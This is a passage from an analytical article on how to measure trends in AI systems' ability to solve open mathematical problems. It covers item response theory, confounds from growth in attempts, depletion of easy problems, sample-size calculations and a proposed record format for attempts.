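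Without a list of the failures, nobody outside OpenAI can standardize the October results in this way. Leech and colleagues note that 372 out of 4,000 (9.3%) is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later list may have been harder, and success rates by class would show whether it was.

Problems can also be classed by subject instead of by difficulty rating. The 1,642 open statements in *Formal Conjectures* have subject tags, so one could at least compare systems on the same mix of number theory, combinatorics and geometry. Subject is a crude substitute for difficulty, because each field has both exercises and famous conjectures.

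### Estimating difficulty from the results

*Item response theory* estimates difficulty from the results themselves, without expert ratings. Educational testers use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a system solves a problem is

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. The system's chance of solving the problem is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and about 5% if it is three units lower. Fitting the model means finding the values of θ and b that make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a number that describes how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones.

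In the simple form, difficulty cancels out when two systems attempt the same problems. If exactly one of them solves a problem, the odds that it was the first are e^(θ₁ − θ₂), however hard the problem is. If the first system alone solves 30 problems and the second alone solves 10, the odds are 3 to 1, so the estimated gap in ability is ln 3, or about 1.1 units.

Researchers have applied the method to AI benchmarks by treating models as the pupils and benchmark questions as the exam. They use it to estimate a model's score on a long benchmark from a small selection of questions, to place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and to find faulty questions, such as ones that strong models fail more often than weak ones. The method works well when many models have answered many questions with mixed results.

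Open problems rarely provide such data. Once an AI system solves one, the proof becomes public and Epoch AI retires the problem from *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, so there may be few comparable attempts by other systems. If two systems tried lists with no problems in common, the method can't compare them, because adding the same number to the second system's ability and to the difficulty of every problem on its list wouldn't change the formula's predictions. The lists need some shared problems, or a third system has to attempt both. HorizonMath's solved Level 0 problems could partly serve this purpose, though a model may have seen their solutions in training.

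Difficulty is hardest to estimate for problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Four failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only a solve probability above 53%, so the problem's difficulty could be anything from roughly the system's ability upwards. A problem three units above the system's ability would remain unsolved after four attempts 82% of the time, and one ten units above it almost always. Four failures therefore hardly distinguish the two, although the first would take about 21 attempts to solve on average and the second about 22,000. The fitting procedure pushes an unsolved problem's difficulty b towards infinity, because that fits the failures best. Analysts can prevent this by assuming a typical spread of difficulties in advance, but then the estimate for an unsolved problem comes mostly from that assumption.

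Applied to Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra, the method gives a finite difficulty to only three of the 68 conjectures. Ignoring differences in budget, problem 1, with two successes in four attempts, has an estimated difficulty equal to the system's ability, and problems 548 and 571, with one success in three, are 0.7 units harder. The system never failed on problems 74 and 126, so their estimated difficulty has no lower limit. It never solved the other 63, so their estimated difficulty has no upper limit.

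With enough data, these estimates could supply weights that don't depend on anyone's opinion. One choice is 1/p, where p is a reference system's probability of solving the problem. If the reference system tries each problem once, its expected weighted count equals the number of problems tried. A system twice as likely to solve each problem would have twice that expected count. With GPT-6 Astra as the reference, #1 would have a weight of about 2, and #548 and #571 about 3. For the 63 conjectures it never solved, p is unknown and may be zero, so there is no way to weight a later system's solution to one of them.

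## What it takes to infer a trend in capability

Difficulty classes help in comparing systems that people test at about the same time. A trend is a comparison across months or years, and in that time the users, the prices and the lists of problems change along with the systems. Growth in a count is the product of two factors:

growth in count = growth in attempts × growth in success rate

The success rate here is the number of credited solutions divided by the number of attempts. If the count of credited solutions rises from 10 to 60 while attempts rise from 500 to 2,000, the sixfold growth combines a fourfold increase in attempts with a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate, from 2% to 3%. Someone who knows only the two counts of solutions can't calculate either factor.

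Knowing the success rate still wouldn't settle whether the systems had improved, because other causes change it too:

| Cause | Effect on attempts | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better systems | Often up, because good results attract users | Up |
| More users | Up | Depends on their skill and on the problems they bring |
| More attempts at each problem | Up | Down, because solving a problem twice adds nothing to the count |
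| Larger budgets | None, or down if total spending stays the same | Up |
| Cheaper computation | Up | Up, if users spend the savings on longer attempts |
| Longer lists | Up | Depends on how hard the new problems are |
| More complete announcements | None | Up, because more successes get credit |

A change in the rules for credit has the same effect as the case in the last row. For example, after Epoch AI introduced its "human + AI" label in September 2026, an AI count could include solutions that it would previously have excluded.

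The arXiv census in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found 73 papers with substantive AI use in March 2026 and 632 in the first 20 days of August, a thirteenfold increase in the daily rate. If the share of attempts that end in a paper stayed the same, attempts also rose thirteenfold, and a thirteenfold rise in solved problems over those months would not be evidence of better systems. If that share quadrupled, attempts rose only a little more than threefold.

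The census also allows a rough guess at how much of the growth is general adoption. The number of papers per day that disclosed AI help with language and formatting rose about sixfold (165 papers in March, 641 in the shorter August period), and better theorem proving can hardly explain that. The number per day in which AI helped to construct a proof rose nearly fourteenfold (50 papers, then 445). If the sixfold rise reflects a general increase in mathematicians' use and disclosure of AI, a factor of about 2.3 remains for proofs. Better models could explain that factor, but so could publicity, since the unit distance and Jacobian results gave mathematicians a reason to try the models on their own problems.

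### Using up the easy problems

On a list that doesn't change, a system that doesn't change solves fewer problems each month, because the easy ones go first. The invented list of 700 problems had 100 easy ones (10% per attempt), 300 medium ones (1%) and 300 hard ones (0.01%). Suppose the same system makes one attempt a month at every problem that is still open:

| Month | Easy problems left | Medium problems left | Solved that month | Share of open problems solved |
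|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 13.0 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 297 | 12.0 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 59 | 285 | 8.8 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 31 | 269 | 5.9 | 1.0% |
| 24 | 9 | 238 | 3.3 | 0.6% |

The monthly count falls by more than half within a year, although the system is as good as before. If a new system with twice the chance of solving each problem took over in month 12, it would solve about 11.7 problems that month, a tenth fewer than the old system solved in month 1.

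A count can stay flat while the systems improve rapidly. To keep solving 13 problems a month, the systems would have to improve every month, and by month 12 be 3.6 times as likely to solve a given problem as at the start. Tao reports that three sweeps of the Erdős problems found nothing new after the first burst, as one would expect if the models of the day had already solved the problems within their reach.

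New problems complicate this. The Erdős database grew by about ten entries a month, from 1,105 at the end of October 2025, according to Bubeck and colleagues, to 1,221 a year later. Suppose the invented list grows by 14 problems a month in the original proportions, including two easy ones. The stock of open easy problems shrinks until the system solves two a month, the same number that arrive. With a system twice as good, the stock settles at ten easy problems instead of twenty, and the system still solves two a month. A better system solves more easy problems each month at first, but in the long run the monthly number depends on how many easy problems people add.

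### Running every new system on one fixed set

The most direct way to measure a trend is to run each new system on the same problems, with the same statements, tools, budget and number of attempts. FrontierMath Erdős has this design. The tools matter because a new system may use them better than its predecessors could. Adamczewski and Bloom report that copies of the model that share the work and an offline library of papers made no difference to accuracy on the OEIS conjectures, but they included both in the Erdős benchmark in case future models benefit. Anyone who changes the tools later would have to rerun at least one older model with the new tools, or the effect of the tools could be mistaken for progress in the models.

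When a budget is fixed in dollars, the solve rate can rise because tokens get cheaper, even if the model is no more capable. On the OEIS conjectures, the solve rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so an unchanged model would gain about ten points on the same budget if its token prices fell by 90%.

Fixing the number of tokens instead doesn't fully solve the problem, since one token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. It is best to run each system at several budgets and publish the whole curve of success against spending, along with the token counts. Adamczewski and Bloom had token counts for every attempt, so they could correct their costs when GPT-6 Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive as they had assumed. Token counts would also let others recalculate the cost of old and new runs at a single date's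 prices.

A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful over time. Systems may come to solve nearly all of it, which is why OpenAI moved on to open problems. The Free Press Journal reports that the company expanded these evaluations after its models' scores on existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. Solutions to open problems can also become training data. Epoch AI publishes some of the Lean proofs and full transcripts from its own attempts and links to OpenAI's proofs, and a company that collects web text to train its next model may collect these too.

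Removing the solved problems from the comparison discards exactly those on which earlier systems succeeded. One can instead report a range. Suppose a model trained in 2027 resolves all 17 of the conjectures that had solutions by the end of October 2026, along with 4 of the other 51. It may have learned some or all of the 17 solutions in training, so without them it would have resolved between 4 and 21 of the 68 (6% to 31%). The range is wide, but its lower end doesn't depend on any leaked solution.

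Using new problems avoids leaks, but the new problems may differ in difficulty from the old ones. First Proof uses a new batch of ten each time. In February 2026, according to Liu, experts accepted about five answers from an internal OpenAI model and six from Aletheia. In June, seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one of four systems. Tao says the June systems used publicly accessible models, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The problems, the systems and the method of counting all changed between the batches, so it is unclear what the rise from six to seven means. If the organisers ran one older system on every batch, its results would show whether a new batch was harder than the last.

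Large sets of new problems are available. The newsletter dlscience introduced OpenConjecture, a collection of 890 conjectures from papers uploaded between 2 February and 17 March 2026, or about 140 a week, with plans for weekly updates. Such lists may become harder as AI use spreads, because authors who use a strong model will settle some of their conjectures before posting the paper and leave only those the model couldn't. An older system run on each week's conjectures would then solve a smaller share over time, and the decline would measure how much harder the conjectures had become.

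### Running older systems on problems solved later

When a system solves an open problem, researchers can test older systems on the same problem. If an older system also solves it under the same conditions, the solution didn't depend on a new ability, and people could have had it earlier if they had tried. Two cases give partial evidence of this kind. Liu writes that days after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. A commenter made a similar claim about older models and the problem of non-sofic groups.

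A proper retest needs several precautions:

- The older model's training data must end before the solution became public, and the model must have no internet access during the test.
- The prompt must ask for a proof or a disproof in neutral terms. Telling a model that the unit distance conjecture is false would save it from the mistake most mathematicians made.
- The older model must still be available. Companies withdraw old models, and Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra that outsiders may be unable to run.
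- The newer system must also attempt the problems again.

The last precaution is to retest the newer system on the problems it solved, which corrects for luck. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The newer one tries all 100 and solves about 10. If researchers then give only those 10 to the older system, it solves about one, and the newer system seems ten times as good. If the newer system tries those 10 again, it also solves about one. GPT-6 Astra proved #548 and #571 in only one of three attempts each, so it could lose much of its apparent lead on such problems in a retest.

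Running an older system on the problems a newer one solved can show that the older system was already capable of a particular result. But the list leaves out problems that only the older system can solve, so the difference between the two systems on it will usually exaggerate the trend, even with repeated runs.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids part of this difficulty because five models tried all 68 conjectures before most of the solutions existed. Of the 17 problems with solutions by the end of October, GPT-6 Astra had solved two within the benchmark's limits and the other four models had solved none. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, none of the five had a published training cutoff after June 2026, so none should have learned the solutions in training. The comparison still lacks an attempt by OpenAI's unreleased model at the same 17 problems for $300 each, which would help separate the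 effect of a better model from that of a larger budget or more attempts.

### Modelling the monthly chance that a problem falls

Rerunning systems costs money, and outsiders can't rerun private ones. A third approach uses the history of solutions. An open problem's *hazard* is the chance that it is solved in a given month if it hasn't been solved already. If the problem receives k attempts that month, its hazard is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same chance of at least one success as in the formula for the expected count.

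To find a trend, an analyst would let p, the probability of solving a problem, depend on the problem's difficulty and on the ability of the systems in use that month, as in item response theory, and estimate how ability changes. The estimate would include problems that stay open, because a month of failed attempts is also evidence.

Inferring a trend in capability requires knowing the number of attempts. In an invented example, people make one attempt at each of 600 open problems in one month and solve 12. In a month later that year, they make three attempts at each of 580 open problems and solve 20. The count rises by two thirds, and the share of problems solved rises from 2% to 3.4%, but the chance of success per attempt drops from 2% to about 1.2%. An analyst who didn't know about the extra attempts would infer that capability had improved.

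The drop to 1.2% doesn't prove that the systems got worse either, because the remaining problems may be harder, as they are in the later months of the three-class list. An analyst with only the monthly totals couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result about a different curve. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, plots agents' success rates against the time a human needs for each task. Several analysts had concluded from the shape of these curves that an agent's chance of failing per minute falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the same curve can arise when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two explanations, provided that the runs are independent and the model's other assumptions hold, because the chance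 that two runs of one task both succeed depends on how much the tasks differ. Single runs can't show how much they differ.

Zhao's warnings about repeated runs also apply to open problems. Runs that start together may fail together because they share infrastructure, like the 16 attempts on Erdős problem 125 that all timed out, so Zhao pairs runs from different batches. The choice of tasks to repeat can also bias the estimate. In one calculation, the quantity Zhao estimates has a true value of 1, which means a constant failure rate. If a task's chance of being included equals the agent's chance of solving it, the estimate is 1.73, and the failure rate seems to fall steeply as the task goes on. Rerunning mainly the problems that a system has already solved introduces a similar bias. Choosing reruns by a rule that doesn't depend on earlier results, such as a random tenth of the list, avoids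 it.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, asked whether past waiting times could predict when open conjectures would be proved. They couldn't reject the simplest model, in which each conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved per year. But they concluded that there were too few data and that conditions had changed too much for a meaningful answer. The number of mathematicians had grown roughly exponentially, which hid the true distribution of waiting times. Growth in the number of AI users causes the same difficulty, over months instead of centuries.

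Their 1% also can't serve as a baseline for the Erdős problems. On a list of 650, it would mean six or seven solutions a year. Bloom's site was already recording five or six a month before AI systems began contributing, though some of those were old solutions that people had only just noticed.

### How many problems a comparison needs

Suppose one system solves 3% of difficult open problems and its successor solves 6%. If the two systems attempt separate lists, the number of problems that each needs is approximately

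n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 3% and 6%, the bracket is 0.0855 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 750. That is more than the 652 problems open in the Erdős database when Bloom chose his 68. Two separate lists would need about 1,500 problems in total.

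| Success rates to tell apart | Problems needed per system |
|---|---|
| 3% and 25% | 35 |
| 3% and 10% | 190 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |

With 68 problems per system, the chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% is only about 12%. The error bars on FrontierMath Erdős show one standard error, or about two percentage points either way for a score of 3%. Such a range contains the true value at best about two thirds of the time, and it is less reliable for scores near zero.

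Comparing systems on a shared list usually takes fewer problems. As in the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5, one system must solve at least six problems that the other misses, and miss none that the other solves, to pass an exact test at the 5% level. If the systems are equally good, a split of six to none in either direction has a probability of 3.1%, and five to none has 6.25%. If the weaker system solves one problem that the stronger one misses, the stronger must solve at least eight that the weaker misses. If the weaker solves two, the stronger must solve at least ten.

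A shared list reduces the number of problems needed only to the extent that the two systems solve the same ones. If the newer system solves everything the older one solves and another 3% of the list, about 265 shared problems give an 80% chance that it solves the six extra problems needed to pass the test. At $300 an attempt, running both systems would cost roughly $160,000 if every attempt used its whole budget. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, the shared list would help very little, and about 750 problems would again be needed. On Bloom's 68 conjectures, a newer system would have to solve everything the older one solves and about 12% more of the list to have the same 80% chance.

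These figures assume one attempt per problem. Repeated attempts would reduce the effect of luck on each one.

### A minimal record of attempts

All three designs need information about attempts that failed, and much of it costs almost nothing to save at the time. A minimal record would have eight fields:

- **Problem:** the exact statement, with a link to its source.
- **Date:** when the attempt took place, which may be long before anyone publishes the result.
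- **System:** the model, its version and training cutoff, and the tools it could use.
- **Budget:** the limits on money and time, and the tokens the attempt actually used.
- **Number of attempts:** every run on the problem, including runs that crashed.
- **Human help:** who chose the problem, wrote the prompt and gave hints along the way.
- **Outcome:** solved, partly solved, wrong, already known, or no answer.
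- **Later corrections:** each change with its date, next to the original entry.

GPT-6 Astra's disproof of #1 seemed to fit the $300 limit until the cost was recalculated. This case shows why the last field should add to the others instead of overwriting them. If a record keeps both the original and recalculated costs, a reader can count the solution as evidence of ability and exclude it from the scores at $300.

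Jiang and colleagues propose a longer checklist that also covers the proof environment, intermediate files and the history of reviews. They distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it and reconstructing the argument independently. Rebuilding or reconstructing a proof can confirm that it is right, but finding out how often the system succeeds requires rerunning the process.

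Three large published efforts supply different parts of the record:

| Field | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release | *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | All 68, failures included | Solved problems, plus a total of about 4,000 tried | Named problems in papers that disclose AI use |
| Date | Given for solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts | Date of release | Date the paper appeared |
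| System | Named, with tools | Unnamed and unreleased | As authors name it, sometimes only "ChatGPT" |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Not collected |
| Number of attempts | One per problem, with extra attempts listed separately | One prompt to one agent for nearly every paper, by OpenAI's account | Not collected |
| Human help | None during an attempt | One write-up edited by people; prompts not released | Type of AI use, from the authors' disclosures |
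| Outcome | Lean proof, or none | Proofs, many of them in Lean | Taken from the authors' descriptions |
| Later corrections | Public list of later solutions, updated by hand | New versions, with earlier ones kept public | Check of a sample by hand still under way |

FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to a complete record. Its main gap is that Adamczewski and Bloom left out extra attempts that infrastructure failures had ended early. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating ability, but reporting how many there were would help readers who want to know the full cost.

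OpenAI's release has the most solutions and the least information about each attempt. OpenAI didn't name the model or disclose the prompts and computing time for each problem, as International Business Times reports. Its advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose all three, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI presumably has most of the missing information in its logs.

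Smaller efforts fill some of the gaps. DeepMind searched a known list of 353 Erdős statements with a limit on each search, but repeated its runs only on the nine it solved. Tao's wiki classifies human help and earlier literature more carefully than any of the three efforts in the table, but doesn't record failures. Ivanisvili and Seven's website records failures and reviewers' labels, but only for what people choose to submit.

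None of these sources covers the mathematicians and hobbyists who try a problem in a chat window and give up. Others could estimate how many attempts they make even if they never publish their failed proofs. A monthly survey could ask a random sample of mathematicians how many open problems they had given to an AI system, how often they had tried each one and how many were solved. A year of responses would give a direct estimate of how fast attempts by professionals are growing.
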